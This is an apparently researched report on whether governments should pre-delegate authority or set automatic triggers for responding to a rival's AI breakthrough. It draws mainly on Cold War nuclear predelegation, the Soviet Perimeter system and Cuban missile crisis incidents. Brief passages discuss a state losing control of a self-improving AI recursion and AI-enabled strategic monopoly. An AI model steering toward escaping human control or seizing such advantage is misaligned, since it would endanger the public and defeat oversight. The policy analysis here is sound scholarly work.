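# Pre-delegated Authority and Automatic Triggers for Responding to a Rival's AI Breakthrough

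## What does it mean to decide in advance how to answer a rival's AI breakthrough?

Governments sometimes decide how to respond to a crisis before it happens. A president can authorize military commanders to act without asking him under certain conditions, as Dwight Eisenhower did with American nuclear weapons in the 1950s. A government can also announce a limit and promise to respond if anyone crosses it, or set up a response that takes effect without a further decision from its leaders. Since 2025, security writers have been asking which of these arrangements, if any, would suit a rival's sudden advance in artificial intelligence (AI).

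Suppose an intelligence agency reports that a rival state's AI systems now design their own successors. Engineers at the rival's main laboratory still watch the work, but they no longer choose the experiments or write the code, and the time between new models is shrinking. The agency has one human source and some intercepted messages, and it rates its confidence as moderate. Officials must now choose a response, which could be to wait.

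The case is imaginary, but some people close to the technology expect something like it soon. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned late in 2026 that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026), who was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until that year, expects much faster gains within a year or two for the same reason. Both are forecasts by people who hold posts in or near the industry.

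There are five steps between the agency's report and any act against the rival. Analysts detect the change, then assess whether the machines really work alone or merely help a great deal, and whether the rival's lead will last. A leader decides on a response, which might be a protest, an offer of talks, sabotage or nothing. Someone with the legal power to do so authorises people to carry it out, and they execute it. Without an advance arrangement, the last three steps all wait until the assessment reaches the leader. An advance arrangement removes that wait for one or more of these steps, or makes them quicker.

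### Five arrangements

Under pre-delegation, a leader authorises a subordinate, months or years in advance, to act when stated conditions hold. The subordinate then decides whether to act in the particular case. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, a 2017 chapter on nuclear and cyber weapons, point out that the practice is far older than either, since naval captains used to sail with orders for what to do while out of reach of home. Legally, the instruction takes the place of the order the leader would presumably have given. In the AI case, the head of a cyber command might hold a signed order allowing her to disrupt the rival's training runs (the long computations that produce new models) once two agencies agree that the rival's systems operate autonomously. She could still doubt the evidence and call the president before acting.

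An automatic trigger is a condition that sets off a response without a leader having to decide on or authorise it during the crisis. Software might carry out the response, or officers might do so under orders to act as soon as the condition holds. The response therefore depends entirely on detection and assessment, because nobody later in the process has the authority to stop it. Feaver and Geers draw a similar distinction between pre-delegated and automated response. They think some automation is inevitable in defending computer networks, where an attack often does its damage before an officer can weigh the evidence. They do not think the same of an aggressive counter-attack, which would need a good deal of human planning anyway.

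The term "red line" can be confusing because it has a stronger and a weaker meaning. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, uses it for thresholds that trigger large responses from developers or governments, and its participants disagreed about whether such thresholds would work. In ordinary diplomatic use, a red line is a limit that a state says it will respond to if a rival crosses it, but the state's leader can still choose whether and how to respond. Analysts know what to look for, which helps their assessments, and a leader who does nothing after the line is crossed loses credibility. The line doesn't have to be precise. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Nobody has specified what a jet must do before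 a member state shoots it down, and he thinks this uncertainty still restrains Russia.

An escalation ladder is a list of responses ordered from mildest to most severe. The best-known one for AI is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. The ladder runs from espionage to broader war. Officials with a ladder can decide faster because their options are already listed, but it gives them no additional authority to act.

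Standing authority is a law, order or finding that permits a class of actions before any particular case arises. (In American practice, a finding is the document a president uses to approve covert action.) Rules of engagement work this way. Feaver and Geers mention that American forces in Afghanistan could return fire, and even pursue attackers beyond the edge of a base, without new permission. In the AI case, the agency's lawyers would have little left to do, but someone would still have to decide to act. The line between standing authority and pre-delegation is blurry, and a single document can provide both.

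| Arrangement | Who decides in the actual case | When | Discretion that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-delegation | The subordinate who holds the authority | When the stated conditions appear to hold | Some: the subordinate judges the conditions and can usually hold back |
| Automatic trigger | Nobody; the leader chose the condition earlier | Before the crisis | Almost none, beyond judging whether the condition holds |
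| Red line | The leader | After the crossing | Wide, at a cost in credibility if nothing follows |
| Escalation ladder | The leader, rung by rung | During the crisis | Wide: the leader can stop or skip rungs |
| Standing authority | Whoever the law or order names | Case by case | Wide inside the permitted class, none outside it |

States can combine these measures. A government might announce a red line, plan a ladder of responses in case it is crossed, and pre-delegate authority for only the mildest response. It might also do the first two without delegating any authority.

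### Why a lead in AI might count for so much

Few officials would consider any of this for an ordinary technical advance. The argument that AI is different starts from what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which fully autonomous AI systems do the research to build their successors. They imagine one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, and then 10,000 copies of it. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. A competitor who began that year a few months behind could end it several years behind, as measured by the old pace.

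The fear is that a rival's breakthrough could end in a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate all others. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer the term "strategic monopoly" and describe ways a state could gain one by undermining nuclear deterrence. An AI-designed sensor might locate every missile submarine, for instance, or an AI-designed defence might stop missiles in flight. They also warn that a state that loses control of a recursion endangers its neighbours as well as itself, so a rival has grounds for alarm whether the project goes well or badly.

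There are good reasons to doubt the first part. Delaney thinks that even an early superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence, because a state can disconnect its command systems from outside networks, and a disarming attack that mostly worked might still leave it dozens of warheads to fire back. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that the winner would still have to turn its AI into wealth, power and influence, which could sometimes prove unworkable.

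Officials act on what they expect, however, and Delaney estimates a roughly 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone built superintelligence. This is one researcher's estimate, but it shows that a person can doubt the danger and still take the fear of it seriously.

### Preventive and preemptive action

Preemptive action is taken against an attack believed to be imminent. Feaver and Geers quote General Curtis LeMay, who led the American bomber force, telling a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. Preventive action is force or sabotage against a threat expected later. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two precedents from the nuclear age. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed striking the Soviet Union to thwart its rise, and the United States seriously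 considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

Sabotage of a rival's AI research would nearly always be preventive. In the imaginary case, a laboratory has become very good at making better AI, but no attack is imminent. Writers on the subject use the terms loosely, and Delaney at one point describes attacks on AI projects as "pre-emptive" when they are preventive by the definition above. The difference affects what a trigger would have to detect. A trigger for a pre-emptive strike could detect visible evidence of an attack, such as bombers on a runway. The case for a preventive strike rests partly on a prediction about what the rival could do with its machines in a year, and would want to do, which no sensor can confirm.

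### The always/never dilemma

Most of what is known about delegating dangerous decisions comes from nuclear weapons, and the usual statement of the central difficulty comes from Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University. In *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, Feaver (2017) told a Senate committee that nuclear weapons must always be available when a legitimate leader orders their use, even after a devastating surprise attack, because otherwise an enemy has reason to strike first and early. He said they must also never go off by accident or without a proper order, because a single detonation could escalate into catastrophe.

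For the "always" half, the United States pays for communications meant to survive an attack and trains crews to have options ready at any hour. For the "never" half, it fits warheads with sensors that prevent detonation unless the weapon has gone through the exact physical sequence of a real launch. Later in the Cold War it also put code-operated locks on weapons near likely battlefields. A measure for one half can weaken the other, since a lock that stops a thief may also stop a loyal officer who has lost contact with headquarters.

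Pre-delegation is the clearest example. An enemy who kills the president gains less if other people may order retaliation, so pre-delegation strengthens the "always" side of the dilemma. Feaver worried that a commander might then use a weapon without authority, or in the confusion of battle. His chapter with Geers explains why this is hard to prevent with technical safeguards. Pre-delegation is meant for when all contact with political leaders has failed, so the commander must already hold everything needed to give a valid order. The commander could therefore make an unauthorised order look authorised to everyone below. Feaver and Geers add civilian control as a third demand, which turns the dilemma into a trilemma.

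In *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, Arceneaux (2023) argues that giving lower-level commanders authority to use nuclear weapons early in a crisis makes nuclear use more likely, even if neither side crosses an established red line. Feaver told the senators that removing people from the decision altogether had been technically possible for decades, but that every generation of strategic leaders had thought it extremely foolhardy.

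The "always" half of the dilemma looks different for AI. Nuclear pre-delegation was mainly meant for cases where the enemy had killed the leader or cut off communications, whereas after a rival's AI breakthrough the leader would be alive and reachable but might run out of time in which sabotage could still work. On the "never" half, Feaver and Geers doubted that the dilemma applied to cyber weapons in quite the same way as to nuclear ones, because the effects of cyber attacks are often temporary. That seems fair for the lowest rungs of an escalation ladder, but it is much less reassuring for a kinetic attack, the destruction of a data centre by missiles or bombs, on the soil of a nuclear-armed state.

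### Has any government done this for AI?

By December 2026 no government had publicly adopted pre-delegated authority, an automatic trigger or a fixed ladder of responses to a rival's AI breakthrough. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) found that even states' red lines on AI were unclear. In August 2026 CNAS was still urging American policymakers to use a scenario exercise to rehearse when and how they might intervene against a Chinese project to build human-level AI. Researchers have proposed more explicit schemes, including *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that allows limited force as a last resort.

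Governments have opened lines of communication. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* ("super intelligence" is President Trump's name for AI). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, in which they also promise a channel for incidents. They were still developing it in November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Such a channel could help officials with the first two steps, detection and assessment, but it commits neither government to any response.

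Trump and Xi Jinping went a little further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the source for their agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent adds that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", while the Chinese state news agency's version refers more generally to keeping AI under human control. If the understanding holds, it would count against an automatic trigger run by AI software, but nothing in either account would stop a human officer from using pre-delegated authority.

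Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the Director of National Intelligence, has 120 days to advise on AI policy. Wasinger and Yang (2026) write in *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* that its brief reportedly includes how the government should respond to AI incidents. An incident need not be a rival's breakthrough, so the advice may not cover breakthroughs. Chessen (2026), in *Maintaining Freedom of Action*, a presentation for the research organisation RAND, warns against committing to any one superintelligence strategy too early or too late, because either mistake rules out options.

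Public silence about pre-delegated authority is weak evidence that none exists. U.S. presidents began delegating nuclear authority in the 1950s, but Feaver and Geers write that the public record still had many gaps after declassifications began in 1998. When they wrote in 2017, outsiders did not know whether any American commander still held such authority.

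## How did Cold War governments delegate nuclear use in advance?

The American case is by far the best documented. The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, spent years appealing for declassification, and a government panel released many of the key documents between 1998 and 2012, some with passages still blacked out. Burr (2020) explains in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* that President Truman had reserved decisions about nuclear use for the president, a rule that still stands. Eisenhower kept the rule but made exceptions, beginning with air defence, where a mistake seemed likely to do the least harm.

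### Nuclear weapons against bombers

In 1954 Eisenhower asked James Killian, the president of MIT, to lead a panel of scientists and engineers on the danger of surprise attack. The panel's report of February 1955 recommended nuclear warheads as the main weapon for air defence, because a large blast would make up for poor aim. It also asked for "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads". According to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010), the panel reasoned that defenders needed to hit bombers far from their targets, as soon as radar found them, and that a call to the president could use up the available time. The panel also expected little harm on the ground, since the warheads were small and would explode at high altitude. It estimated that all of them together would roughly equal one strategic bomb.

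Eisenhower signed the authorisation on 18 April 1956. It covered American territory and the air defence zones along the coasts. The first nuclear rocket for fighter aircraft, the Genie, did not enter service until 1 January 1957.

This first delegation was barely secret. General Earle Partridge, who ran continental air defence, told *U.S. News and World Report* in September 1957 that he could use any weapon he had against a hostile aircraft without contacting Washington first. The Pentagon had cleared the interview. It tightened its rules on the subject a year later, after the *New York Times* repeated the story and caused a stir.

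### The authorisation of 22 May 1957

Eisenhower had meanwhile asked the State and Defense Departments for a broader policy. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (Wellerstein, 2020) summarises a draft from February 1957 that already contains most of the later conditions. A commander could act only if he could not get a decision from the president in time, and not in response to minor attacks or attacks on minor forces. He could use only the number and size of weapons that the military targets required, and he had to report to the president immediately. The reporting duty probably bound the commanders who received the final orders, but this is uncertain because it comes from a draft and the government still withholds parts of those orders.

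The president approved the final version on 22 May 1957. James Lay, executive secretary of the National Security Council, set out its terms in a 1958 analysis, *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*. It allowed the use of nuclear weapons to defend the United States against attack by air or sea, and to defend American forces abroad or in international waters against Soviet or Chinese bloc forces. It also provided for retaliation after a nuclear attack on the continental United States.

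Eisenhower's signature did not immediately give anyone new power. The Defense Department first had to write implementing instructions, the State Department had to agree to them, and the president had to approve them, which took until January 1959.

### How Eisenhower tightened the wording

Some of the delay came from a dispute between the two departments, and some from Eisenhower's own editing. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes a meeting on 27 June 1958 at which the president objected that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", but accepted that a rapid response might require "greater delegation". The departments disagreed about whether agreements with host countries should bind American forces abroad. Eisenhower ruled that commanders had to respect such agreements,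 but told the State Department to seek changes to any that interfered with self-defence.

Lay's queries about the next draft show how hard it is to write a condition that a distant officer will read correctly. The draft defined an attack as a "major hostile assault" that posed an immediate and vital threat to the country or to its major forces. One of its examples was a submarine trying to enter a major American harbour submerged, although this would be a single vessel that had not yet fired. The draft also let a commander assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack came from the Soviet bloc. Lay asked whether, in the Middle East, it might belong to someone else. He also noticed that commanders could strike all parts of an attacking force, including those inside Soviet bloc territory. He thought that, with long-range weapons, this might amount to retaliation,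 even though the draft treated it as defence.

In December 1958 Eisenhower insisted that the top commanders get his specific approval before passing the authority further down, for instance to the general in charge of the Seventh Army in Europe. In November 1959 he wrote to Thomas Gates, the deputy secretary of defense, that the language must not risk "giving license" to the Pentagon and the commanders. He wanted to approve any supplementary guidance himself, and he asked Gates to meet the commanders so that they would all be of "one mind" about what the orders meant. Burr reads these interventions as an effort to prevent reckless or accidental use, and the documents support that reading. Eisenhower still went ahead with the delegation after two years of editing.

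### What the instructions allowed

The general instructions are dated from 28 January 1959 to 12 May 1960. Each commander then received his own version. Some accounts date Eisenhower's approval to early 1959 and others to late 1959, probably because they refer to different documents. The National Security Archive dates the commanders' versions to about December 1959.

The authority went to a handful of very senior officers, among them the heads of Strategic Air Command (the bomber and missile force), European Command and Atlantic Command. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* calls them "Authorizing Commanders". They could use nuclear weapons when "the urgency of time and circumstances" clearly ruled out a decision by the president or a successor. Each commander had to make sure he did not assume this authority "through accident or misinformation", and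 it lasted only until he could reach the president or whoever was empowered to act for the president.

If a nuclear attack struck the United States and the president and his successors were out of contact, the secretary of defense or the top commanders could order retaliation. Overseas, retaliation was allowed only if Soviet or Chinese forces were attacking major American forces with the "evident intention of rendering them militarily ineffective" (quoted in National Security Archive, 2001).

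A conventional attack could meet that test. Apart from a reference to missiles, the instructions did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on forces abroad. In Burr's example, if Warsaw Pact armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with conventional weapons, the head of European Command could have responded with nuclear ones. Eisenhower had reservations about this, but it matched NATO planning at the time, which relied on using nuclear weapons early in any big European war.

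The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* covered the case of a commander who had lost contact with home and did not know why. He had to identify every possible means of communication beforehand and try them all. Only if communication proved impossible could he assume that the United States had been attacked. Eisenhower had wanted a commander to know "in fact" that a nuclear attack had occurred, and losing contact falls well short of that. As a precaution in this case, the Joint Chiefs required the commander to warn the crews of his manned retaliatory forces that he might recall them before they reached their targets.

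### Why the instructions were secret

John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, told Eisenhower in June 1958 that the instructions were bound to leak to allied governments. He feared that the allies would then try to restrict American use of nuclear weapons or even expel American forces. Disclosure would also have done political damage at home. In the dispute over the drafts, State Department officials had argued that keeping nuclear use under the president's control had great political advantage. Eisenhower seemed less worried about leaks. He answered that only six or seven commanders would read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

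The US government kept pre-delegation secret even after the reasons for secrecy had passed. During the 1964 election campaign the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, spoke publicly about it, and President Johnson denied that such authority existed. Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson never corrected the record. Historians began to write about the instructions in the early 1980s, and the documents became public almost two decades later.

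### From Kennedy to "Furtherance"

Kennedy learned of the arrangements on 19 January 1961, the day before he took office, when Eisenhower's aide Andrew Goodpaster showed him a book of the advance authorisations. According to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), Bundy warned him less than two weeks later that a subordinate facing a large Russian military action could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative" if he could not reach the president. Kennedy left the orders in place through the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Burr attributes this to Kennedy's reluctance to overturn a major military decision by the general who had commanded the D-Day landings.

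Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, had turned against predelegation by January 1963. He worried that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and concluded that only the president should decide to launch. In March 1964 he nevertheless recommended updated instructions to Johnson, by then code-named "Furtherance". Johnson approved them on 26 March, believing they were basically the same as Eisenhower's.

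Bundy condensed them for Johnson that September in the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964). It is the clearest surviving statement of who could do what:

| Situation | Did the commander have to try to reach the president? | Permitted target |
|---|---|---|
| Air or space nuclear attack on the United States | Not if the delay would prevent him from stopping it | Military targets in the air or at sea |
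| Imminent missile attack on the United States from the sea | Not if the delay would prevent him from stopping it | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the United States | Yes, by every effort | The Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major American forces at sea or abroad | Yes, by every effort consistent with preserving his command | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

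Bundy thought these rules reflected Eisenhower's belief that using nuclear weapons was much less serious when they would hit only military forces. Commanders therefore had the most freedom high in the air and out at sea, and had to try harder to reach the president the closer a weapon would land to cities. By 1964 at the latest, the ban on striking the Soviet Union in response to an attack on forces abroad had also settled the problem Lay had raised, that defence could slide into retaliation.

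Johnson changed the orders on 15 October 1968. At a meeting the day before, Defense Secretary Clark Clifford explained that "Furtherance" existed to prevent a breakdown in the chain of command if an attack killed the president or nobody could find him. According to *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012), the old plan called for a full strike on both the Soviet Union and China, even if only one had attacked. Johnson's advisers wanted commanders to make a "limited response" against the country responsible, and to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. The old orders could also have turned a small or accidental attack into a general war. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, told him, "This was dangerous." The Joint Chiefs agreed without dissent.

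The old orders, as Burr describes them, are hard to reconcile with Bundy's summary. In 1964 the orders permitted no strike on the Soviet Union in response to an assault on forces abroad, and Bundy did not mention China. The Joint Chiefs' earlier orders to Strategic Air Command also limited retaliation to the enemy "identified as responsible for the attack". Perhaps the advisers in 1968 were discussing both the commanders' authority and the war plan they would have carried out with it. The first joint American war plan did target both China and the Soviet Union, and Burr asks which "plan" the advisers meant. In 2012 the government was still withholding most of the 1964 text, so the most alarming account rests on a few lines of meeting notes.

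Burr also calls the old response "automatic" or "nearly automatic". As this report uses the terms, it was pre-delegation, since a general still had to conclude that the conditions held and give the order. The orders offered no middle course between a huge attack and nothing. There is less evidence for the period after 1968. The incoming Nixon administration inherited "Furtherance", and research by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, indicates that pre-delegation lasted at least into the late 1980s.

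### Perimeter

The Soviet Union went further towards automation, though the evidence is much weaker. Few official documents on its Perimeter system are public. Blair described the system in print in 1993, and the fullest accounts in English are David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* and Nicholas Thompson's article in *Wired*, both from 2009. Both rely heavily on interviews, most importantly with Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear command systems.

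Soviet leaders feared that an accurate American strike could kill them before they gave an order to retaliate. Perimeter was meant to get the order out regardless. Hoffman's and Thompson's accounts agree on most of the sequence:

1. In peacetime the system lies mostly dormant. During a crisis, senior leaders or the General Staff switch it on, which also gives advance permission for what follows.
2. A network of sensors looks for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as flashes of light, radiation, seismic shocks and sudden changes in air pressure.
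3. If the sensors register an attack, the system checks whether communication links to the General Staff still work. In Thompson's version, if the links survive and no further signs of attack appear for some time (he suggests between 15 minutes and an hour), it assumes that somebody in authority is still alive and stands down.
4. If the links are dead, authority to launch passes to a small crew of duty officers in a deep bunker.
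5. If the crew acts, special command rockets take off and fly across the country, sending launch orders by radio to whatever nuclear missiles remain.

People are therefore involved twice, first when leaders activate the system and later in the bunker. The United States had something similar to the last step: from the 1960s until 1991, it kept a few missiles that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads, to broadcast orders if other links failed. The American missiles had no sensors to detect whether a commander was dead.

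The command rockets are the best-documented part of the Soviet system. Engineers flight-tested them from 1979, and Hoffman describes a full trial in November 1984 in which a command rocket in flight transmitted the launch order to an intercontinental missile. The system went on duty early in 1985. In December 2011 Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told a Russian newspaper that Perimeter still existed and was on duty.

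Former officials' testimony conflicts on whether Perimeter could have launched without its crew. Hoffman reports that Soviet officials considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. Other former officials, interviewed for a Pentagon study in the early 1990s, contradicted one another, and some described a system that needed no human at the final step. Yarynich's account is more detailed and has the support of later writers, so the version with a crew is more likely. How much choice the crew had is unclear because their orders are not public. If the officers could weigh the evidence and refuse to launch, Perimeter was pre-delegation with an elaborate set of conditions. If they had strict orders to launch once the sensors indicated an attack and communication lines were dead, it was an automatic trigger with people carrying out the last step.

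Yarynich also defended the system as a restraint. A Soviet leader who received an ambiguous warning of American missiles would otherwise have had minutes to launch or risk losing the ability to retaliate. With Perimeter switched on, he could wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the warning proved true. The argument is serious, but Yarynich helped build the system, and no known crisis has tested his claim.

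### The letters of last resort

Each new British prime minister handwrites identical letters to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack destroys the government. The navy keeps each letter in a safe on board. A commander opens it only after concluding that the government has been destroyed and that neither the prime minister nor a nominated deputy can give an order. The historian Peter Hennessy has reported that a commander's checks include listening for BBC Radio 4. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

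No letter has become public, so accounts of their contents come from former officials and prime ministers who chose to talk. The options usually reported are to retaliate, to hold back, to leave the decision to the commander, or to place the submarine under an ally's command. James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, later told Hennessy that he would have used the weapons if he had thought it necessary.

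Eisenhower's instructions gave a commander conditions and left him to judge whether they were met and whether to fire. A British letter may contain the prime minister's actual decision, written in peacetime without any knowledge of the war. If the letter orders retaliation, the commander only has to establish that Britain has been destroyed, which makes the arrangement close to an automatic trigger, though its only machinery is a safe and a radio. If the letter leaves the decision to him, it is the broadest kind of pre-delegation. The British system also allows more time than Perimeter, because a submarine that is hard to find does not have to fire within minutes, and its commander can listen for a long time before opening the letter.

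### An attack already under way

In all three countries, the orders depended on events that were observable in principle: bombers crossing a coast, explosions, or a long break in expected communications. The American provision for an imminent missile attack from the sea came closest to allowing early action, and it was preemptive by the definitions used here. But it applied only when a hostile vessel was about to fire, and it allowed strikes only on military targets in the air or at sea.

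None of the published terms covered a rival's future capabilities. Eisenhower's instructions were still in force when American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but they gave no commander authority to begin such an attack, however alarming the intelligence. Preventive action remained a decision for the president to make at the time.

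## How well did control hold once nuclear authority had been delegated?

As far as the public knows, no officer has ever fired a nuclear weapon without authority, and no commander has ever used the authority that Eisenhower and his successors delegated. But officers well below the few commanders Eisenhower had authorized apparently came to believe that they could act alone. In October 1962, American and Soviet officers also had the means to fire nuclear weapons while their leaders knew little about what the officers were doing.

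### Admiral Felt and the Pacific

Eisenhower had insisted that his top commanders get his approval before passing their authority further down. The main evidence that one of them passed it down comes from Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers. Around 1960, Ellsberg was a RAND analyst on loan to the navy's research office, and he became a consultant to Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific. Ellsberg studied how officers at each level, down to the pilots, would react to an order to launch.

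In his book *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), Ellsberg reports that contact between Felt's headquarters in Hawaii and Washington failed for part of every day. Felt's orders allowed him to fire only if there had also been an attack, but nobody above him could overrule him during an outage. Hawaii also repeatedly lost contact with ships and bases in the western Pacific, so Felt gave the commanders one level below him, typically two-star officers, similar authority for when they could not reach him.

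Some officers further down the chain of command also thought they had this authority. In *'Nuclear War Planner' Reflects On The Cold War* (Davies, 2017), Ellsberg describes visiting Kunsan, an American air base in South Korea, where the commander believed he could send off his planes if he thought they were in danger. The pilots were supposed to circle at a rendezvous point and return unless they received a positive order to attack. Ellsberg asked what they would do if they heard nothing and suspected that their base was gone. The commander thought most would come back, but said that if one went ahead the others might as well follow, because war would be on. Ellsberg also found that the plans contained no message for stopping planes that had received a valid order to attack.

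Ellsberg no longer had the papers that might have proved his account of sub-delegation in the Pacific. He had copied them, but his brother hid the copies in a rubbish dump, which a tropical storm scattered in 1971. Schechtman's *Daniel Ellsberg on Nuclear War* explains that Ellsberg rebuilt the story from notes and memory. He also used files that the government declassified later, which confirm that Eisenhower delegated authority to his most senior commanders and worried about it spreading. When some of these files came out in 1998, the Los Angeles Times article *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reported that it was still unclear how many commanders had received the authority. Blair's *Loose cannons* (2020) also describes sub-delegation in the Pacific, but Blair may have relied on Ellsberg.

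Ellsberg's record as a witness is fairly good. *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'*, a 1977 newspaper report on Papers Past, reports him telling much the same story about Kunsan, including that a major there had 12 aircraft, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb. He also said that Eisenhower had given the Pacific commander written authority. A year earlier a retired vice admiral, Gerald Miller, had told a House subcommittee that he seriously doubted Eisenhower had delegated any such authority. The 1998 documents showed that Ellsberg was right about Eisenhower and Miller was wrong. Felt's own sub-delegation still depends mainly on Ellsberg's word, and the Kunsan major may have been mistaken about his authority, though he would still have had 12 armed aircraft under him.

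### Nuclear-armed fighters over Alaska

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Captain Charles Maultsby left Alaska in a U-2 spy plane and strayed over Soviet territory. According to ArcticToday's *When an off-course U-2 spy plane out of Alaska nearly triggered war*, he heard balalaika music and Russian voices on his radio. Soviet fighters took off from two bases with orders to shoot him down, and American F-102 interceptors went up to protect him. Earlier that week, ground crews had replaced the F-102s' conventional missiles with nuclear-armed Falcons.

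Any of the F-102 pilots could have fired, because each controlled his plane's missile and had nobody else on board to object. Their authority to fire is much less clear. Eisenhower's 1956 authorisation for air defence responded to the threat of bombers, whereas the F-102s faced fighters chasing an intruder near the Soviet coast. The National Interest's *A U-2 Spyplane Went Missing Over the North Pole* describes the air force as having "entrusted" such weapons to lower-ranking officers, which could mean authority to use them or only custody.

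The two groups of fighters never met. The Soviet pilots broke off, and Maultsby, almost out of fuel, glided to a small Alaskan airfield. No commander's decision or safety device prevented a nuclear shot that day, although an American pilot might well have held his fire if he had met a Soviet one. Accounts disagree on details such as the level of alert. The most thorough account, a 2008 Vanity Fair article, relied on interviews, Maultsby's unpublished journals and a few official documents because the government's investigation was still secret.

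### Soviet commanders in Cuba

General Issa Pliyev, who commanded Soviet forces in Cuba, had short-range nuclear weapons for use against an American invasion, including cruise missiles, Luna rockets and aircraft bombs. *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations* (Kramer, 1995) points out that the Soviet Union had not even told its East European allies that tactical missiles were there. American planners did not know about the warheads either. General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the deployment, revealed them about thirty years later. According to the National Security Archive, the procedures for controlling them have puzzled historians ever since.

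Historians mainly dispute what Pliyev could do before 22 October, when President Kennedy announced the blockade. Ellsberg told Davies that the Soviet leadership had already delegated nuclear authority to local commanders. Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* is more cautious. The case for delegation rests on instructions that nobody signed or sent, and the incomplete evidence suggests that on 22 October the Kremlin explicitly banned the use of any nuclear weapon on the island.

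Five days later, Malinovsky (1962), in his *Telegram from TROSTNIK* (the Soviet defence minister's code name), told Pliyev, "We categorically confirm that you are prohibited from using nuclear weapons". The ban applied to missiles, cruise missiles, Luna rockets and aircraft unless Moscow ordered otherwise, and Malinovsky asked Pliyev to confirm receipt. That same morning, according to Vanity Fair, Soviet troops had moved nuclear-armed cruise missiles to within 15 miles of the American naval base at Guantanamo Bay.

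This is the one October episode in which central control was the main safeguard against nuclear use. Given the telegram, *Nuclear Crises, 1961–1963*, a chapter on the presidential adviser Paul Nitze, goes too far in saying that the harsher action he wanted against Cuba "would have precipitated" Soviet nuclear use. But the telegram was only an order. If an invasion had cut Pliyev's link to Moscow, he or his officers would still have had the weapons, and as far as historians know there were no code locks on them.

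### Submarine B-59

Malinovsky's telegram did not mention torpedoes. Four Soviet submarines had sailed for Cuba on 1 October, each carrying one nuclear torpedo, and they took their orders from the navy. The National Security Archive (2012) reports that the captains had spoken instructions to use it if an American attack holed the hull. The US Navy, unaware of these torpedoes, planned to drop small practice charges to make submarines surface. Washington had sent the Soviet Foreign Ministry a description of the signal on 24 October, but the captains later said the description never reached them.

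American ships and aircraft were hunting one of these boats, B-59, on 27 October. Its batteries were running out and the heat on board was terrible. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, came close to using the nuclear torpedo, but the accounts of how close conflict:

- Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team on board, said Savitsky ordered the torpedo readied and shouted that they would die but sink the Americans. Savitsky then consulted Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and a political officer, and decided to surface.
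- Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, placed the crisis after B-59 had surfaced. American planes were firing cannon and shining searchlights, and Savitsky thought war had begun. He called for a dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and calmed him down, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.
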